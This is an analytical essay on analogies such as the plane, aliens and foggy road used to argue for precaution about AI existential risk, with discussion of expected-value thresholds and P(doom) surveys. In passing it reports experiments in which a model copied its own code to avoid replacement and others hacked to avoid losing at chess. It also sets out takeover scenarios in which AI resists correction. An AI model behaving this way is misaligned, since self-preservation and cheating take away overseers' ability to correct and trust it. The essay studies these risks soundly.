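# Analogies that argue for a response to uncertain AI risk

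## How an analogy can argue for an action

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone or take control from humans, while others find that far-fetched. Many people are unsure, and much of the argument aimed at them compares building AI to something else, such as boarding a plane that has a ten percent chance of crashing or receiving a message that aliens will arrive in thirty years. These decision-guiding analogies are meant to show how one should act under a risk, and they leave open how likely the risk is. Each starts from a familiar case, such as the plane, where most people agree what to do. Opponents of precaution also use such analogies.

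King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and found that he could no longer eat. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) place this story at the start of a longer argument that AI is dangerous. According to this argument, people will fail to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. Whatever its goal, the AI will tend to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. It may also improve its own design until it becomes a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. By the time people notice that it is doing the wrong thing, it will resist correction, and they will be unable to overrule it. The Midas story illustrates only the first step, so judging whether the conclusion is true requires checking the other steps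 as well, against what is known about real AI systems.

*A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (Bengio, 2025) compares developing AI to driving loved ones up a newly built mountain road in thick fog, with no signposts or guardrails and steep drops on either side. Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, advises ignoring the people who urge everyone to step on the gas, and building guardrails. A driver can see that slowing down is sensible without knowing where the cliffs are. To support his advice, Bengio has to show that developing AI resembles the drive in the ways that make slowing down right.

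(The fog story is not pure advice, though. The driver glimpses the drops, and the drops are there because Bengio put them there. He argues for them separately, citing experiments in which one AI model copied its own code to avoid replacement and others hacked a computer to avoid losing at chess.)

The philosopher Govier (1989) distinguishes these two uses in *Analogies and Missing Premises*. An inductive analogy supports a prediction. For example, some people argue that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. That argument works only if slavery did end, if citizens' campaigns had much to do with it, and if war resembles slavery in how hard institutions resist reform. An a priori analogy supports a decision, and its starting case can be invented. Govier's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which a person wakes up plugged into a sick violinist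 who needs that person's body to stay alive. The argument depends on whether someone who woke up like this would have to stay connected, so it doesn't matter that nobody ever has. For the same reason, "no airline would sell tickets for that plane" is not an objection to the plane analogy.

### The parity argument

Applied to AI, this second kind of analogy gives a parity argument:

1. In the familiar case you would take the precaution, and you would be right to.
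2. Certain features of the case make it right, such as the chance of disaster, the size of the loss and the price of being careful.
3. AI is alike in every one of those features.
4. So you should take the comparable precaution with AI.

Woods and Hudak (1989) argue in *By Parity of Reasoning* that when two arguments are at parity, either both succeed or both fail. A reader who is certain that slowing AI down would be foolish can therefore accept the likeness and conclude that people are too timid in the familiar case. So the argument is persuasive only where people firmly agree about the familiar case.

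Step 3 requires less likeness than people tend to assume. Differences such as AI having no wings, or software not being a mountain road, matter only if they bear on the choice. Woods and Hudak discuss a father who gives pocket money to one young son and so, it seems, ought to give some to the other. The father may have a reason to refuse if the other boy has been naughty, but not if the boy is merely left-handed.

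Irrelevant similarities also give an analogy no support. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives an absurd example. "Has the same color as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

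The entry describes a way to tell which features count, proposed by Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, who is now well known for work on AI risk. Suppose a used car's value to a given buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Then two cars that match on those six features are worth the same to that buyer, whatever else differs between them. An analogy backed by such a rule is as conclusive as a proof, but people rarely have the rule.

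Govier makes a related point about critics. We often see that two cases are alike before we can say exactly which features make them so. A critic who supplies a general principle on the arguer's behalf and then refutes it may therefore have refuted something the argument never relied on. For example, someone might answer Bengio that ambulance drivers rightly hurry through fog. That refutes the principle "never drive fast when you cannot see", but it doesn't undermine Bengio's comparison unless there is a similarly urgent reason to hurry with AI. Some people think there is, because AI could discover cures that would save lives. Govier advises critics to compare the two cases directly and look for a difference that matters.

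### The threshold rule

For many choices about precaution there is a rule of the kind that Davies and Russell had in mind, or at least a decent first attempt at one. It comes from weather forecasting, where *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it back to work by Ångström in 1922. Let p be the chance of disaster, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and r the share of the chance that the precaution removes. Take the precaution if

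p × r × L > C

The reasoning uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of C + p × (1 − r) × L, because C is certain and part of the risk remains. The second figure is lower exactly when p × r × L is greater than C, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above C / (r × L), the precaution threshold.

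Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, credit the simplest version to a 1952 paper by Thompson, who assumed that protection prevents the whole loss. In 1976 Murphy extended it to protection that only reduces the loss, and r does that work here. (Halving the chance of a loss and halving its size have the same effect on the average.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a smoke alarm and its batteries cost $40 over ten years, that a fire nobody notices in time would destroy $200,000 of property, and that the alarm halves the chance of such a fire. The alarm is worth buying if the chance of such a fire over those ten years, without the alarm, is above a threshold of 40 / (0.5 × 200,000) = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

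The alarm's $40 price is only part of C, because the cost of a precaution includes everything given up by being careful. An alarm also goes off when toast burns. If the household would pay $160 to avoid ten years of that, C becomes $200 and the threshold rises to 1 in 500. Sprinklers might remove 90 percent of the risk for $9,000, which puts their threshold at 1 in 20. A family that puts its chance of such a fire at 1 in 200 should therefore buy the alarm and skip the sprinklers, even though the danger is the same in both calculations. Each precaution has its own threshold, so whether a risk is high enough to act on depends on the action being considered.

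The rule also requires less precision about p than it seems to. The family doesn't need to know whether its risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 300, because the alarm is worth buying at both risks and the sprinklers at neither. Precision matters when a precaution is expensive and its threshold falls within the range of risks that people disagree about.

People who have the rule still need analogies like the plane or the foggy road because the rule doesn't supply a value for L. People find it hard to say how much they would give up to avoid a catastrophe, but much easier to say whether they would get on the plane. We can roughly infer their threshold from their answer.

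### What the rule leaves out

Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth what they would do at various chances of a tornado. At a 25 percent chance, 19 percent of the firms said they would take costly action, rising to 51 percent at a 50 percent chance and 64 percent at a 75 percent chance. The rule predicts this pattern if firms differ in how much they could lose and how much it costs them to stop work. Each firm can also act on its own threshold, which nobody can do with a risk that falls on everyone at once.

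The rule accounts for neither consent nor fairness. In the smoke alarm example, a landlord might have to pay for the alarm while the tenants would lose their belongings or their lives. The alarm may not be worth buying if L includes only the landlord's losses, but it plainly is if L includes everyone's, and the rule does not settle whose losses to include. Even with everyone's included, it would let the landlord impose a risk without asking the tenants, as long as the total costs and losses favored doing so. Bengio's essay touches on the same problem. He puts all of us in the car, but the economic rewards at the end of the road await only "some".

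Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Never acting has a lower expected loss than acting every day, but it leaves the user exposed to an occasional terrible month. In Stephenson's simulation, a forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should raise a false alarm on about 8 percent of harmless days, while one who wants to limit losses in the worst months should accept about 23 percent. Minimizing expected loss may therefore lead to too little caution about rare and ruinous events. It is harder to say how far this reasoning applies to a disaster that can happen only once, because there is no series of months over which to compare losses.

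Sometimes nobody can measure p. A forecaster can count past tornadoes, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this size to count. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that without such evidence, experts often rely on their best guesses. Lohn grants that these guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends adding methods that handle uncertainty without a single probability.

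### If the chance is this high

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a risk of death that Jones puts at roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending could be worthwhile. As a parity argument, this is weak at step 1, because what people did in the familiar case is not always what they should have done. Jones admits there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount to give up for Covid.

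Jones also calculates directly how much reducing the risk is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. However, spending will not remove the whole risk, and r matters as much as p. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged a little over 8 percent of GDP. The best level was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or because spending could not reduce it.

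Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that nobody has to believe in a 90 percent chance of catastrophe to want action, and that 1 percent is enough to justify a great deal. This is a conditional claim of the form "if the chance of disaster is about this high, then act like this", and it leaves open whether the chance is that high. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, with no special appeal to future generations.

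A conditional claim can be true even when the danger isn't real. "If there is a one in twenty chance of fire tonight, sleep somewhere else" is good advice even about a house made of wet stone, which is very unlikely to burn. Someone who replies that AI is harmless is disputing the "if", which doesn't refute Jones or the foggy road analogy. That objection is legitimate, but it needs evidence about AI, and the analogies contain none. Likewise, getting a listener to admit that they would stay off the plane doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as the plane. Any recommendation to act needs both the conditional claim and a separate claim about how probable the danger is.

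In the AI debate, the second claim is usually stated as a P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that figures of 10 or 20 percent, and some far higher, reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method exists for setting the odds, and that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include lesser catastrophes. Two people who both say 10 percent may therefore have different losses in mind. Because the rule multiplies p by L, combining one person's probability with another's idea of the disaster gives a meaningless product.

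Three questions are worth asking of any analogy used to guide a decision. The first is where the probability comes from, since the familiar case usually comes with one and AI does not. The second is what the precaution would give up, including benefits that would arrive later or never. Staying off a plane means missing a trip, whereas staying away from a technology could mean losing the cures it would have brought. The third is about agency: who chooses to run the risk, who bears it, and whether anyone can decline or stop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio puts his children, his grandchild and his students in the car on the mountain road, where only the driver can steer.

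## A message that aliens will arrive in thirty years

For a long time, a common reason for ignoring the risk from AI was that superintelligence, if anyone ever built it, was many decades away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others answered with a story in which a far more advanced alien civilization tells us that it will reach Earth in about thirty years. Hardly anyone thinks we should wait until just before the aliens arrive to start preparing.

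### How the story changed

In 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an early version of the analogy in an opinion piece in The Independent whose headline begins "Stephen Hawking". They doubted that, if aliens told us they would arrive in "a few decades", we would just ask them to call when they got here and promise to "leave the lights on". But they thought humanity was treating AI in more or less that way. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI, which they thought might help to end war, disease and poverty.

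Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, gave the aliens a fixed date in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). Crediting Russell, Harris has them write that they will arrive in 50 years and that we should get ready. In Russell's own book *Human Compatible* (2019), the warning is an email giving thirty to fifty years, and humanity's answer is an automatic out-of-office reply. (The blogger Scott Alexander's alien starship, which is already in sight, is a story about uncertainty and has little to do with delay.)

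Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also compares AI to aliens, but his version has no advance message or long journey. In October 2026 he told the Guardian, "Now we're creating alien beings", and said we have only "a couple of years" to adapt (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). The phrase appeared again in November in Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). Hinton told Kennedy that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people are putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with it. He uses the comparison to convey how strange and dangerous AI is, so it is more a claim about the danger than advice on when to start preparing.

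Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objects to such warnings. In September 2026 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that Hinton's figure of a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Huang also said that predictions of doom "are hurtful", as Scribner reports in *Enough predictions* (2026). Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. That is a fair defense of a conditional claim, but Hinton's "a couple of years" is a prediction, and Huang is entitled to ask where it and the 10 to 20 percent come from. Even if Huang is right about both numbers, it doesn't follow that a danger thirty years off can wait, which is the point of Russell's story.

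### Why a distant date is no reason to wait

Harris says that AI researchers who want to be reassuring most often point out that superintelligence is probably 50 or 100 years away. He calls this a "total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Russell makes the same point in a passage from *Human Compatible* that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes. He says the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long a solution takes to prepare (the lead time).

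As a parity argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. If superior aliens announced that they would arrive in some decades, we would start preparing now, and we would be right to.
2. It would be right because preparing could take decades and we could not be sure of having enough of them.
3. Superintelligence may also be decades away, nobody knows the date, and learning to build it safely may take just as long.
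4. So we should start preparing for it now.

An example with invented dates shows how much uncertainty about the arrival date matters. Suppose that preparation takes 20 years and that the aliens are equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. If we start today, there is a 25 percent chance that they arrive before we are ready, because years 10 to 20 make up 10 of the 40 possible years. Each year of delay adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance.

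| Start preparing | Ready | Chance that the aliens arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 20 | 25% |
| Year 10 | Year 30 | 50% |
| Year 20 | Year 40 | 75% |
| Year 30 | Year 50 | 100% |

If we delay preparation for ten years because the average arrival date is year 30 and preparation takes 20 years, we will be late half the time. The delay doubles the risk of being late, even though the aliens cannot arrive in the first ten years.

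A distant arrival date can sometimes justify waiting. If the aliens were certain to land in year 50 and preparation took exactly 20 years, we could safely do nothing for the first 30. Waiting becomes risky when the arrival date or the preparation time is uncertain enough that we might not be ready in time. Harris's aliens arrive on a known date, so his version depends entirely on his other point, that we have no idea how long preparation will take. Russell's email gives a range of dates, but if preparation took exactly 20 years, even its readers could safely wait ten years before starting.

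Russell's case about AI involves more uncertainty than the email in his analogy. He wrote in 2019 that he expected superintelligence in about eighty years, later than the typical AI researcher did. But he also called its arrival inherently unpredictable and thought it could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough was missing, according to *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias.

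The value of early preparation depends on the threshold rule. Suppose the aliens are 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe if they arrive before we are ready. Waiting ten years then adds 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. Starting now rather than in ten years is worthwhile if the extra cost is less than 2.5 percent of the loss in a catastrophe.

When Russell wrote his book, the response under discussion was so small that it hardly needed the alien analogy to justify it. Slate Star Codex repeats a joke from the book that the skeptics and the believers hold the same position and differ only in which half they say first. Both think that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, and that we shouldn't panic or try to ban AI research.

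### What comes free with the aliens

Anyone who tells the alien story gets several things for free that they would have to argue for in the case of AI.

The aliens announce their arrival, so the listener doesn't have to estimate how likely it is. The message also reaches everyone at once, and nobody looks foolish for reacting to it. With AI there are only forecasts, and experts disagree about them.

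The aliens are also plainly superior to us, since they can cross interstellar space and we can't. Harris argues that AI will surpass us too, based on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. He adds that a machine only as smart as a team of university researchers, but a million times faster, would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Some AI researchers rejected the conclusion at the time. In *Human Compatible*, Russell disputes a report that called superhuman robots probably impossible.

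Many listeners will infer a threat from the messages, although none of them contains one. Livio recalls two of Hawking's warnings in *Intelligent Machines* (2015). In 2010 Hawking warned that, judging by how humans have behaved, an advanced alien civilization would probably destroy us, and in 2014 he warned that full AI could end the human race. A listener who shares Hawking's fear of aliens may carry it over to AI without hearing any argument that AI is dangerous.

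Finally, the aliens differ from AI in that nobody on Earth is building them. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, calls it a "conceptual trap" to take AI systems as given and then try to make them safe. He compares this to trying to make whatever is inside a newly landed spaceship safe for humanity, and adds, "Good luck with that." He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, much as engineers can analyze the whole structure of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. This doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2014, when he used the aliens to make a point about timing. But people who accept that point may come away thinking that AI will arrive whatever anyone does.

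### Objections to the likeness

One objection is that aliens, unlike AI, would have evolved. Evolution favors creatures that compete for territory and resources, so a visiting species might have its own ambitions, whereas engineers choose what an AI is for. Hinton answers that an AI pursuing whatever goal people give it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma reports in *'Godfather' of AI explains how humanity could end* (2026). Russell adds that companies train language models to imitate humans, who did evolve, so the models are likely to pick up human goals.

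The conditional claim holds whoever is right about AI's motives. People who read the aliens' message wouldn't know what the aliens wanted either, but most would still want to prepare. The objection would justify waiting only if it showed that harm was too unlikely to be worth paying even a few researchers to work on.

Another objection is that no message has come, so we can't be certain of an arrival. The example can include this doubt. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the aliens are coming, waiting ten years raises the chance that they catch us unprepared from 12.5 percent to 25 percent. The added risk is half what it was when arrival was certain, so it's worth giving up only half as much to avoid it. The objection lowers the probability of arrival but does not change the conditional claim.

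In the example, waiting for a clear sign is safe only if the sign comes at least 20 years before the aliens do. A sign five years ahead would leave us 15 years short. Hinton thinks some signs of AI risk have already come. He told the Guardian that rogue AI agents communicating with one another, which people used to dismiss as science fiction, are now a reality.

A third objection is that we can choose what to build, or whether to build it. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post about risks of extinction and of vast suffering, calls the alien analogy flawed partly because humans can shape AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilization. The post addresses the idea that AI would be as dangerous as alien life, so the objection applies more directly to Hinton's version of the analogy than to Russell's. It doesn't justify doing nothing in either version, because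 if people can influence what arrives, preparation removes a larger share of the risk, which lowers the precaution threshold.

Not building superintelligence would remove the risk altogether, but someone would have to make that happen, and an agreement between rival companies and countries also takes time to reach. Harris thinks there is "no brake to pull", because intelligence is too valuable for people to stop improving it. Russell estimates that AI with general abilities like ours is worth $15 quadrillion or more, and says that every step toward it makes stopping harder. Hinton has wondered whether we would have been wiser never to develop AI, in a remark that gave TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* its headline.

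Preparing for aliens takes money and effort, but it doesn't delay anything that people want. People can choose to postpone AI, but that would also postpone any cures it might bring. The alien analogy is therefore a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't justify a pause without a further argument about what people would lose by waiting.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is a parity argument for waiting. Nobody should be working on Martian overpopulation today, and if superintelligence is similar in the ways that matter, nobody needs to work on it today either.

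It is sensible to ignore overcrowding on Mars partly because the problem is distant, but also because we would have clear warning well before we needed to act. Nobody lives there yet, and a colony would presumably take generations to fill up. Its residents could count themselves as it grew, and Earth could stop sending more people. Overcrowding would also be a nuisance long before it was a disaster. Ng's comparison therefore works only if superintelligence would also give us long and obvious warning, and the comparison contains no evidence that it would.

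Russell objects in *Human Compatible* that people are already putting enormous resources into building more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe there.

Ng and Russell could both accept that a problem needs early work if its warning signs would leave too little time to solve it, and not otherwise. They disagree about whether AI is such a problem, and neither the Mars analogy nor the alien analogy can settle that.

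### Preparing for something nobody understands yet

The objection that early preparation may be wasted challenges the conditional claim itself. Even if the aliens are coming, it may be pointless to start building defenses before we know what they are like.

Suppose that in ten years better tools will have cut the preparation time from 20 years to 12. If we wait for them, we will be ready in year 22 instead of year 20, and the chance of being late rises from 25 to 30 percent. Saving eight years of effort might well be worth the added risk. If the tools cut the preparation to 8 years, waiting is better, because we would be ready in year 18. Waiting makes us ready sooner only if it shortens the preparation by more than the time we spend waiting.

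Russell's own research is a rough test of the case for preparing early. Slate Star Codex describes his plan for machines that treat people's commands as evidence of what they want, and so would accept being switched off. In his 2024 talk, after more than a decade of thinking about the problem, Russell reported progress in the video game Minecraft and said that a replacement for ChatGPT was still some distance away. By then companies had turned to language models, which, unlike the machines his plan was meant to improve on, do not pursue a single fixed objective. A skeptic could say that he had spent a decade preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Russell thinks that the companies chose the wrong technology. His slow progress also suggests that preparation does take a long time.

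The best reply to the objection is that better tools and understanding come partly from people who start early. Anyone who thinks nothing useful can be done yet should be able to say what they are waiting for and when they would start. Somebody also has to find out how long preparation takes, which the example assumed.

### With three years left

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he thinks there is meaningful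 risk even in the next six to twelve months.

People who accept this forecast don't need the alien story, because three years is soon enough to worry about. The story also can't help settle Christiano's dispute with people who reject the forecast, because that dispute is about evidence, and in the story the aliens announce when they will arrive.

The story's advice also gets worse with dates like these. If the aliens will arrive within three years and preparation takes 20, we will be late even if we start today. Starting now still helps if half-finished preparation is worth something, as it often is, but otherwise we have to prepare faster or delay the arrival. In the original example, delaying the arrival by ten years would cut the chance of being late from 25 percent to zero, but nobody in the story can delay the spaceship.

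With AI, people are trying to do both. Christiano hopes governments will sharply slow AI development, although he thinks the risk would still be "exceptionally high". Kennedy writes that Hinton also wants to slow AI down. According to Constantin, on the day Hinton's Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures.

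Russell's argument is still a good reply to anyone who thinks the problem can be left alone because superintelligence is eighty years away, which was his own estimate in 2019.

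## Boarding a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing

Russell's aliens give people a reason to start preparing early. A comparison with a dangerous plane supports a stronger demand, which is to stop and check before going any further. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay that The New York Times ran that March, asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. (This Harris is Tristan Harris, a founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and not the Sam Harris who told the alien story.)

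The essay then says that in a 2022 survey of over 700 top academics and researchers, half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent or more. It describes technology companies as racing "to put all of humanity on that plane".

The argument is that you would rightly refuse to board, because the people who know the plane best think it may well crash, a crash would kill you, and missing a flight does little harm. On this argument, humanity should not board either, because the people who know AI best think it may well kill everyone. Harari and colleagues wanted to hold the plane at the gate for an inspection, not cancel the flight for good. They pointed out that drug companies have to put new medicines through safety checks before selling them, and they wanted AI to move "at whatever speed enables us to get this right".

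### The comparison returns in 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

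Axios used the plane analogy again. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

This version is closer to what Hubinger believes than the 2023 one would have been. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon improve itself, though he did not explain how it would wipe people out. In the analogy, the dangerous aircraft is therefore one that Boeing has not finished building, and passengers could keep flying in today's planes while Boeing stopped work on the next one.

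People who repeat the comparison tend to lose that detail. BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, took Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction over the coming decades and turned it into the chance that the plane at the gate will crash. (He also said he wouldn't drink a bottle of water with a 10 percent chance of containing poison.)

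Hubinger's figure is not unusual among prominent people in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists figures from above zero for Sam Altman of OpenAI to above 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years about the danger of superintelligence. These are individuals' opinions, whereas the 2023 essay cited a survey, which seemed to be better evidence.

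### Who the engineers were

The survey was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a small research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. The full survey was too long for one person to answer, so each person received a random selection of the questions.

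As a result, only 162 people answered the question behind the essay's ten percent figure. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent. Another 149 people got a broader version about "future AI advances" causing the same outcome, and their median answer was 5 percent.

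Sundin (2023) found in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the phrase "half the engineers" referred to 81 people. So Harari and colleagues were wrong to say that over 700 people had answered. They also described the group as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts chose people who had published at a conference, regardless of where they worked.

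Sundin's other, weaker complaint is that the question had a response rate of 4 percent, which he gets by dividing 162 by 4,271. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the numbers are small because of the random assignment and that very few people skip questions. The 162 are therefore a random sample of those who replied. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so if everyone who replied had seen the question, probably between 42 and 58 percent would have answered 10 percent or more.

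A larger group gave a similar result. When AI Impacts asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, 48 percent of the 559 people who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Harari and colleagues could have cited that figure and still written "half", but they would then have had to add that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero.

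The two wordings are a bigger problem for the survey than the response rate. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the broader event. Yet the people asked about the narrower event gave a higher median estimate. AI Impacts suggested two explanations: chance, or the common tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

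AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2023 with far more people, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

| What the question names as the cause | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 5% (655 people) |

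In 2023, the average answer was 16.2 percent to the broader question and 19.4 percent to the narrower one. With this many people, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the wording is the more likely explanation. If the engineers' estimate depends on how the question was phrased, a passenger should not treat it as a measurement.

### Later surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed around 20,000 authors from six publications and conferences, and 2,778 replied. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave human extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10 percent. On the vaguer question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 38 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent, down from 48 percent the year before. The analogy's phrase "half the engineers" still fit the answers to one wording but overstated the share for the others.

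(A median of 5 percent doesn't mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* corrects. It means that at least half of them put the chance at 5 percent or higher.)

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarmists. Grace has a good answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. This last result clears the survey of the charge that worried people flooded it, but it also weakens the analogy, because many of the people compared to the plane's engineers had given such machines little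 thought.

Grace also admits that nobody knows how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Some mentioned other disasters in their comments. The crash in the essay kills everyone on board, but a researcher who answered "10 percent" may have been thinking mostly of a world in which people survive without any real power.

The figures also cover different lengths of time. Hubinger's 10 percent is for one decade, or about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The median researcher's 5 percent in 2023 was for a century, or about 0.05 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate of the yearly risk is therefore at least twenty times the median researcher's, although the totals differ only by a factor of two.

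More recent surveys have reached smaller and more select groups. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people at a February 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median between 40 and 60 percent before the event started. People who choose to work on AI risk or attend an event about it are likely to think the risk is high, so these results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe now.

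One survey asked something close to the passenger's question of whether the risk is too high to make the trip. *AI and the Future of National Security* describes answers from 111 national security professionals, collected by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of respondents thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The result doesn't show what probabilities they had in mind, but most of them think the plane is already too dangerous for the trip by their own standards.

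### A hunch with a percent sign

The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". Giansiracusa (2023) agreed with much of what the essay recommended, but wrote that flight safety comes from well-understood physics, mechanics and data, whereas the estimates about AI are "just made-up numbers".

Others have since developed this objection. Aircraft engineers estimate the chance of a crash from a century of flights and from tests of wings and engines. Nobody has a record of AI-caused extinctions to count, or a tested theory from which to calculate the chance of one. Shendruk calls a P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special evidence or models to make their hunches about AI and extinction better than anyone else's.

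Knowing how to build AI may not help either, since building something and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. Shendruk quotes the admission in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that there are signs "these experts are not accurate forecasters". Surveying more of them doesn't solve the problem, since in Shendruk's view the average of many baseless numbers is also baseless.

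Stating the risk as a percentage can mislead people. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate, though no field has a track record of predicting such an event. The plane comparison makes this worse because it attributes the number to an aircraft engineer.

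All of this seems right to me about the number, but the passenger's decision depends on the number less than the objection assumes.

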